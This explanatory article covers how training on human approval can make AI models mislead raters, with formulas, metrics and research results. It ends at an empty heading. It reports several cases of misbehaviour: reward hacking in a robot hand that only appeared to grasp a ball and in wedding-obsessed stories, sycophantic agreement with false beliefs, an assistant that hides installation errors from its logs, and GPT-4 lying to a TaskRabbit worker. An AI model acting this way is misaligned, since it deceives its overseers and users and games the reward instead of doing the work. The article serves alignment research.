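# When AI systems can mislead the human raters who train and judge them

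## How human approval is used to train AI models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it mostly on large language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it from the web. A model with only this training tends to continue a document when the user wanted an answer. RLHF uses people's judgments of the model's outputs to correct this.

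The method's developers found early on that raters reward answers that look good to them, and that a wrong answer sometimes looks better than a right one. Training on their approval could therefore make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. How likely this is depends on what the raters see, how much time they have, and how their judgments are used.

### From comparisons to a trained model

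Human judgment is useful in training because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated robot to do a backflip. An evaluator spent less than an hour making about 900 choices between pairs of video clips. The robot trained on those choices flipped more elegantly than one trained on a reward formula that the researchers had spent two hours writing.

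*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind that post, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, set the pattern for later work. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched two clips of one to two seconds each, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. But reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a numerical reward, can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. So the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which clip a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and for the rest, the reward was only an estimate of their judgment.

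Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same idea to a general-purpose language model to produce InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. The researchers then used supervised training on about 13,000 prompts to produce the starting policy. A policy is the model in training, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer.

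Next came the comparisons. For each prompt a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects those numbers to the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

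If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula does not include whether an answer is true, so if raters usually prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model that best fits their choices gives the wrong answer the higher score.

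In the last stage the policy answers new prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, and the reward model scores the answers without any person reading them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the one from the first stage. The second term is a charge for moving away from the start. An answer that the policy has made ten times as probable as before costs 2.3β, and the developers choose β. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The reason for the charge, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains it, is that the reward model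 becomes unreliable on outputs unlike those it learned from. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) still presents RLHF as these three stages with the same two formulas, though developers often repeat the cycle, collecting fresh comparisons on the newest policy's outputs.

Raters preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether a model repeats falsehoods. Training on human approval can therefore raise accuracy too, and the worry is about cases where raters cannot tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

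Direct preference optimization (DPO), one variant, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models. DPO still learns from the raters' choices, including their mistakes. In Constitutional AI, another variant, a model critiques and revises its own outputs against a list of written principles. This reduces the need for human labels, but training then depends on the model's judgments, which can also be mistaken.

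### Paid annotators and ordinary users

About 40 paid annotators provided the human feedback used to train InstructGPT. They had passed a screening test, worked from detailed instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Even so, any two of them agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also note that the annotators had to guess what users wanted because they had not written the prompts themselves. The annotators were instructed to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

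Other preference data comes from users. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter their own prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. These voters know what they meant by the question, but they are anonymous and untrained, and may spend only a minute on the vote. Many people ask a chatbot something because they do not know the answer, which makes it hard for them to judge the response.

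Neither paid annotators nor product users are clearly the safer judges. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators often earn a fixed sum per item, which rewards haste, and that unpaid feedback from product users can be biased or even deliberately poisoned. Findings about one group may not apply to the other, because an annotator with ten minutes and a bonus for accuracy works under very different conditions from a customer clicking a thumbs-up button.

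### Three rewards that can come apart

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. Correctness, written $R^*$, is what the developer wants, such as a working program or a true answer. Establishing it often takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The human rating, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what an individual rater concludes in the time available. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic substitute for that rating, usually computed by a reward model. RLHF directly raises $R^{\text{train}}$, and the other two rise only to the extent that they move with it.

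Their programming task shows how an answer can do well on two of these and fail on the one that matters. Each problem had an average of 34 unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and checks the output. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. In a pilot study, human evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, and these were simple, without large numbers or complicated strings. To imitate this, the researchers set the training reward to 1 for any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests.

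Suppose a program works on short inputs but fails on long ones. It passes the two simplest tests, so $R^{\text{train}}$ is 1. An evaluator tries two or three small inputs, sees the right outputs and approves, so $R^{\text{human}}$ is also 1. The full suite includes a long input on which the program fails, so $R^*$ is 0. The paper includes a real program like this, written with convoluted nested loops, that passed every test its evaluators wrote but was still wrong.

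The two-test reward imitated the raters well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another, while the full test suite's was only 0.49. Matching human judgment more closely would not have closed the gap between the reward and correctness, because the reward would still have favored errors that the raters missed.

### A robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball

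The best-known early example comes from the 2017 project. Evaluators watched single-camera video of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object (a ball, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, 2022). The policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for evaluators to judge depth.

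Here $R^{\text{human}}$ was high and $R^*$ was zero, and more care from the evaluators might not have helped, since the picture lacked the information they needed. Casper and colleagues call this partial observability and class it as a problem that better methods could fix within RLHF, much as the white lines did. When raters have all the information they need and still reach the wrong conclusion, they class the problem as a fundamental limitation, which would take something other than RLHF to overcome. The post doesn't report how often evaluators were fooled by the robot hand or for how long, so the case shows that this can happen but little about how common it is.

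### Fooling the reward model

A policy can also earn a high reward from outputs that no person would approve, when the raters' judgment is sound but the reward model predicts it badly. DeepMind (2017), OpenAI's partner in the project, reported that when human feedback stopped early in training, the reward model sometimes overestimated the reward in situations on which it had received no feedback. In the video game Pong, one agent settled into hitting the ball back and forth without winning or losing points.

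*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a case from OpenAI, where a team trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model learned to steer every story towards a wedding party. Once it inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. People find weddings cheerful, but anyone who read a few of these outputs in a row would have seen that something had gone wrong.

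Researchers call all of this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. The term also covers the robot hand, although in that case people made the error.

How far a reward model goes wrong depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard training or selection pushes towards high-reward outputs. The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, without training the policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the results of both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell.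 For best-of-N it followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the one in the training objective). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and beyond that point drawing more answers lowers the chosen answer's gold score on average. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings.

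More preference data lets a developer usefully optimize a model further, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the useful amount of optimization, measured as KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data therefore raises the useful KL divergence by about 2.3, whereas best-of-1,000 sampling uses about 5.9. Both studies used another model to judge true quality, so they measure how a policy over-optimizes a reward model and do not directly test whether people would be misled.

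Wen and colleagues argue that fooling people is both harder to bring about and more harmful than fooling the reward model. It is harder because the policy is trained on the reward model's scores and never encounters the eventual human evaluator, so whatever works on the reward model has to carry over to people. It is more harmful because people can reject a bad output only once they recognise it. Developers will fix the reward after reading a few wedding stories, but a few persuasive wrong answers may convince them that the model has improved.

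### Misleading people without meaning to

"Mislead" can describe an effect on the listener or an aim of the speaker. An incident in a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4, which Dharna and colleagues also recount, appears to involve such an aim. The testers had given the model access to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, and had suggested hiring someone to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in reasoning hidden from the worker, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," and then claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had set up much of the situation, but the model chose to lie.

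Trial and error made certain movements of the robot hand more frequent because evaluators had approved of them. That process works whether or not the policy represents the evaluators, the camera, or the difference between holding a ball and seeming to hold it. A language model trained on approval might likewise give a convincing wrong answer without representing it as wrong, or it might represent the answer as wrong and give it anyway, and the rater would read the same text in both cases.

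Ouyang and colleagues met this difficulty when they wanted to measure honesty, which would have meant comparing the model's statements with its beliefs. They had no way to infer its beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. Most research on approval training similarly studies effects, such as how many wrong answers people accept before and after RLHF. Wen and colleagues found that this number rose in their experiments, and they called the behaviour "unintended" sophistry. The word refers to the intentions of the developers, who had used an ordinary training method and had not set out to make the model misleading.

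## The theory of why training on approval can favour wrong answers

A short calculation from a starting policy and a reward shows which kinds of answer training will make more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies it to sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. A sycophantic model agrees instead of correcting them. The same calculation works for any other feature of an answer, such as a confident tone or a bug that raters tend to miss.

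### Reweighting the starting policy

RLHF maximises reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting policy. If training reached the exact optimum of that objective, it would multiply each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here β is the optimization pressure. It is the reciprocal of the β that set the size of the penalty in InstructGPT's training, so a larger β here means a smaller penalty and a policy that moves further from the starting policy. Z is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1.

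Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it the other 70%, and each endorsement earns 0.5 more reward than a correction. At β = 2, an endorsement has $e^{2 \times 0.5} \approx 2.72$ times the weight of a correction, so endorsements make up about 54% of the trained model's answers ($0.3 \times 2.72 / (0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7)$). The table gives this case and three others.

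| Endorsement rate before training | Answers that earn 0.5 more | Rate at β = 2 | Rate at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | endorsements | 54% | 76% |
| 30% | corrections | 14% | 5% |
| 1% | endorsements | 3% | 7% |
| 0% | endorsements | 0% | 0% |

Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the change for any behaviour and any reward. Let $g$ be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. Then

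$$\text{change in rate} = \frac{\text{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

with the covariance taken over the starting policy's answers. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so a behaviour spreads exactly when the answers that show it carry more weight than the others. In the 30% example at β = 2, the covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (2.72 - 1) \approx 0.36$ and Z is about 1.52. Dividing gives 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%.

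The product 0.3 × 0.7 in that sum is why training shifts a model less when the model is more certain. For a starting rate $p$ the product is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and falls to zero as the model approaches always or never endorsing the belief. If a model never endorses the belief, training has no endorsements to reinforce. A model that is confident but not certain is less protected, because the reward gap multiplies the odds of endorsement by the same factor whatever the starting rate. With a gap of 0.5, a model that starts at 1% reaches 7% at β = 4 and would reach 50% at a β of about 9.

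When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is roughly $\beta\,\text{Cov}(g, r)$. Only average rewards matter then, so light training makes endorsements more common if they earn more than corrections on average. As β grows, the highest-scoring answers dominate, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of change reverses. In a version of their case with the roles swapped, endorsements make up 30% of answers before training. Every correction earns 1. Nine in ten endorsements earn 0, but the tenth is unusually convincing and earns 5. Endorsements average only 0.5, so light training at β = 0.2 reduces their share to 29%. At β = 1 they make up 71% of answers, and nearly all of them are the convincing kind. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would have concluded that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

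Best-of-N sampling follows a similar law, but it depends on how answers rank rather than on the size of their rewards. An answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than it does. The behaviour's rate therefore changes by $N\,\text{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$. If every endorsement outscores every correction by any margin, best-of-4 returns a correction only when all four draws are corrections. The endorsement rate then rises from 30% to $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%.

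### From raters' choices to the reward

Optimization can only amplify a bias that the reward already has. In RLHF, the reward comes from people's comparisons. The relevant comparisons here are mixed pairs, in which a rater chooses between an endorsement and a correction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first answer's reward minus the second's equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all mixed pairs. They prove that this average equals the gap in average reward between endorsements and corrections if raters' choices fit the formula and the data are unlimited.

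A gap of 0.5 means raters choose the endorsement 62% of the time. This fairly mild preference is enough to raise the share of false beliefs that the model in the example endorses from 30% to 76%.

How often endorsements win isn't enough to predict the direction, though, because a few answers that raters strongly reject can outweigh many that they slightly prefer. Suppose nine in ten endorsements beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters prefer the endorsement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are negative, and endorsements earn about 0.09 less reward than corrections on average.

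Raters' choices may also not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, for example when they prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. Shapira and colleagues give a four-answer case in which the average log-odds favour endorsement by 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model scores endorsements 0.07 lower. They also show that the reward gap can fall short of the average log-odds by at most 0.22 if all the choice probabilities, actual and predicted, lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average. Under those conditions, if the average log-odds favour endorsement by 0.5, the reward model will still score endorsements higher.

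This bias favours whatever the user believes, so collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute doesn't remove it. Raters might know the belief is false but prefer an endorsement because it seems kinder to the user, or they might share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the bias should be worst when people judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from users on answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent annotators, but they did not test this. If they are right, votes on Chatbot Arena and thumbs-up clicks in a product carry more of this risk than labels from annotators who judge answers to other people's prompts.

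### Tests on public reward models

They did test whether real reward models have this tilt towards answers that support the user's view. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set, in versions where the user either suggests an answer or asks if the model is sure of its first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for three reward models that ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer.

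The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and ran best-of-N on a different model's answers. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. Part of this follows from arithmetic, since the same reward model was used to measure the tilt and choose the answers. But the result also carried over from one model's answers to another's, which the arithmetic did not guarantee. The second model also became more sycophantic after training with PPO.

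The 30 to 40% figure is less certain. The two instructions may have produced answers that differed in warmth, length or confidence as well as in agreement, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to style. Not every prompt contained a factual error. One example in the paper asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue. Even at 30 to 40%, the rewards favoured correction on most prompts, so whether training raises sycophancy overall depends on how large the tilts are and how often the model's answers vary between agreement and correction on the prompts where the reward favours agreement. No people rated answers in these tests, so the results give only indirect evidence about raters.

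### A penalty on agreement

If the reward pays too much for endorsing false beliefs, developers could subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty, λ, that stops training from raising the endorsement rate on a given prompt:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among endorsements and among corrections. When every endorsement earns 0.5 more, λ is exactly 0.5 and the rate stays at 30%. When corrections already earn enough, λ is zero. Among all policies that endorse the false belief no more often than the starting model did, the penalized policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what else the raters taught. It doesn't bring sycophancy below the starting level. Computing a separate λ for every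 prompt would be expensive, and a single value for all prompts can hold the average rate steady instead.

The penalty needs two judgments about each training example: whether the user's belief is false, and whether the answer endorses it. The first requires knowing what is correct, which is the knowledge human ratings were supposed to stand in for. The second is difficult because users often imply a belief without stating it, and a model can go along with a belief without affirming it. An AI judge or a small trained classifier could make these judgments, but it would sometimes be wrong, and training against it would reward the endorsements it misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite 2024 experiments in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

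### Raters who see only part of the work

The raters in this analysis prefer agreement. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume raters who lack this preference and judge sensibly, but who see only part of what the model did, like the evaluators who watched the robot hand through one camera. Users of AI agents are often in this position, because an agent may run dozens of commands and read web pages that the user never sees.

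In this model, the AI system sees everything that happens, while the rater sees only an observation, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about the events that might have produced the observation and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. RLHF with unlimited data then maximises how good the work looks to the rater, $J_{\text{obs}}$, rather than how good it is, $J$, which is what the developer wanted to maximise.

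One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure reported in the log is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −8 because the user has to track it down later. A rater who finds no mention of the installation thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. The rater therefore values the blank log at −0.8. An assistant that reports errors is worth 2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. An assistant that hides them is worth only 1 on average but looks worth 4.6 to the rater, so training favours hiding.

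Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the trained policy looks better to raters than the best policy does, and that they overestimate it by more. The opposite failure, overjustification, occurs when raters underestimate the trained policy less than the best policy, but its work is worse as a result. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater thinks there is only a 60% chance that silence means success. A silent success worth 10 then looks worth 6. If the assistant instead prints a long log to prove the installation worked, the nuisance might lower the true value to 8, but the rater sees the full 8 and prefers it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's.

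More suspicious raters would not solve both problems. In the first example, hiding a failure stops being worthwhile once the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%, but in the second, suspicion makes the long log worthwhile.

Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF must produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if each course of events always produces the same observation and the policies that look best are not actually the best. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate this result in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* and show why it holds. A worse policy can look best only if its unearned credit, the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, is large enough to make up for the loss in true value. Hiding errors, for example, lowers true value by 1.5 and raises unearned credit by 3.6. On average, unearned credit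 equals raters' overestimates minus their underestimates, so it can grow only if the overestimates rise or the underestimates fall.

The proof does not address whether the model intends to deceive, and it also applies to DPO, which learns from the same comparisons. It depends on raters not knowing how the policy behaves. A rater who knew that the assistant always hid its errors would value a blank log at −8, and the assistant would no longer benefit from hiding them. Lang and colleagues consider such complete knowledge unrealistic.

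Developers might instead correct for what raters cannot see. If they knew exactly what a rater believes on seeing each log, they could infer the rater's values from the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four versions of the installation tasks. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three versions, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. Even developers who know the rater's beliefs perfectly may still be unable to determine the rater's values, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. They can infer only an average value for the two cases from the ratings, so they cannot tell that the rater would object to one of them.

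*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach. Its simplest version resembles ordinary RLHF, but the reward model learns from what the rater observed rather than from the full record, so it doesn't attribute the rater's approval to events the rater never saw. *RLHS* (2025) extends the concern from hidden events to future ones. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and a model can get a higher rating by encouraging an optimistic guess. The paper proposes simulating the outcome and showing it to raters before they judge the advice.

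Li and colleagues add an AI monitor that reads the full record and reports deception, and a verifier that checks the reports and penalizes the agent for those it confirms. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, honest behaviour scores best if the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds its extra unearned credit. In the installation example, the penalty would have to exceed 3.6 to meet this condition, although any penalty above 2.1 would already make hiding score lower than reporting. A fallible verifier can also work if the penalties remain large enough and its average error on any report stays below half the score for a correct report. With larger errors, a false report could outscore a true one. Their experiments used a language model as the verifier, so they don't show how well people would check the reports.

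### What the theory leaves open

None of these theorems determines the direction of the effect. The same formula that raises a model from 30% to 76% lowers it to 5% when raters prefer corrections. The size of the effect depends on the raters, the starting model and the optimization pressure. Shapira and colleagues' version also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches its exact optimum, neither of which holds in real training. The formulas take the starting policy's answers as given, so they describe how a convincing wrong answer spreads once the model sometimes produces it, but not how often the model produces it to begin with.

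Training can favour wrong answers even without biased raters. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a more general form of the covariance law, which is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The change in a behaviour's rate over one training step equals the covariance between the behaviour and the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. Substituting $e^{\beta r}/Z$ for that ratio gives Theorem 1. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures spread a trait. Both accounts apply to reinforcement learning with or without human feedback.

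Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. A suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so a model that can't yet do the arithmetic gains by following it. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the models ended up with almost no tendency to follow wrong ones. At both 75% and 90%, two of the three runs ended with the model following nearly every wrong suggestion. At 50%, this happened in one of three runs, although all three had the same reward and suggestion accuracy.

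## How to measure the gap between approval and correctness during training

Researchers can measure the gap between approval and correctness on tasks whose correct answers they know and the judge does not. They train the model on approval as usual and keep these tasks and their answers out of training. At intervals they save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint answers the held-out tasks, and the judge accepts or rejects the answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. The researchers then plot approval, correctness and the judge's accuracy against training steps. If approval keeps rising after correctness has levelled off, the judge is accepting more answers from a model that is no longer improving at the tasks.

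The judge can be a person, an AI model or a learned reward model. The same measures apply to all three, but each makes different mistakes, so one judge's curve can't be used to predict another's.

### Measures of a judge's accuracy

Every verdict falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are correct answers that the judge accepts, and false negatives (FN) are correct answers that the judge rejects. False positives (FP) are wrong answers that the judge accepts, and true negatives (TN) are wrong answers that the judge rejects. The error rate is (FP + FN) divided by the number of answers. The true positive rate (TPR) is TP/(TP + FN), and the false positive rate (FPR) is FP/(FP + TN).

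The error rate can flatter a poor judge. Someone who accepted everything would be wrong only 10% of the time about a model that is right 90% of the time. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) guards against this by using all four counts:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{N_{\text{accepted}}\, N_{\text{rejected}}\, N_{\text{correct}}\, N_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

where each $N$ is the number of answers of that kind, so $N_{\text{accepted}}$ is TP + FP.

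The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to correctness, and −1 for one who is always wrong. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends it because it is high only if the judge does well in all four groups (right answers approved, right answers rejected, wrong answers approved and wrong answers rejected).

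Suppose a judge reviews 200 answers from a model before training and 200 after. The table shows two possible outcomes. In one, the model still gets 100 right, but the judge accepts more of its answers. In the other, the model gets 180 right, and the judge accepts the same share of correct answers and the same share of wrong answers as before.

| | Before training | After: more convincing only | After: more accurate only |
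|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| Correct answers accepted | 80 | 85 | 144 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 65 | 8 |
| Approval | 60% | 75% | 76% |
| Error rate | 30% | 40% | 22% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| MCC | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Approval rises by almost the same amount in both cases. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the identity behind this, where $a$ is approval and $c$ is the share of answers that are correct:

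$$a = \text{TPR} \cdot c + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - c)$$

In the first outcome, 12.5 of the 15 extra points of approval come from wrong answers.

MCC falls in both cases, even though the judge is no worse in the second. MCC depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers as well as on the judge, as *Mind your prevalence!* shows by rewriting it in terms of the judge's two rates and that mix. An equivalent form is

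$$\text{MCC} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{a(1-a)}}$$

When nearly all answers are correct, $c(1-c)$ is small, and MCC drops. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) treats falling MCC during training as a sign of reward hacking. This inference is safe only because the paper plots correctness beside MCC, so readers can see whether MCC fell when nearly all answers were correct.

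Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. It carries the same information as TPR − FPR, which is 0.40 before training, 0.20 in the first outcome and 0.40 again in the second. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) argue for MCC instead in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. The simulations in *Balanced Accuracy* don't settle which is better, because they compare balanced accuracy with plain accuracy and two versions of F1, but not with MCC. Neither number is enough for following a model through training, so it is safer to plot the TPR and FPR separately. If the TPR rose from 80% to 95% and the FPR from 40% to 55%, balanced accuracy would stay the same even though the judge would be accepting many more wrong answers.

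### Estimating correctness from approval

If developers know a judge's two rates, they can solve the identity for correctness:

$$c = \frac{a - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 formula for correcting a count made with an imperfect test. Developers check the judge on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong, then apply the formula to a much larger set of answers whose correctness is unknown.

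Before training, the estimator gives (60 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 50%, which is correct. If the developers reuse the same two rates for the model that became more accurate, they get 90%, which is also correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the estimator because it stays unbiased when the data used to check the judge and the data under test differ in their share of correct answers. But for the model that only became more convincing, the old rates give (75 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 87.5%, when the true figure is still 50%.

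*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this failure for AI judges. Using the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for two models biases the comparison if the judge is more accurate on one than on the other, and the bias grows as TPR − FPR shrinks. Training on approval will probably change those rates, because it rewards whatever the judge accepts. Developers therefore have to measure the judge again at each checkpoint, using new answers whose correctness is known.

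### The rise and fall of human preference

The first curves of this kind compared reward with people's preferences and did not measure correctness. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts using a reward model learned from human comparisons. The researchers optimized a series of policies against one version of that reward model, to different degrees, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked them less and less while the reward model predicted that they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. Optimizing ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, also improved quality at first and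 then reduced it, but quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall in 2022 with their "gold" reward model standing in for people. It had 6 billion parameters, and it labelled 100,000 pairs of answers for training smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The best-of-N curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, has a counterpart for reinforcement learning, in which $d$ is still the square root of the KL divergence but α and β take different values:

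$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The predicted gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to the starting policy's score at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, and its predictions held up well. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

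Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, the model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score would keep rising by half a point for each extra point of reward.

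In both experiments, the falling curve measures approval or a proxy for it. The labelers could tell that the summaries had got worse. If they had missed the same faults as the reward model, the curve would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and cite the example of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball.

### Recent attempts to find or predict the turning point

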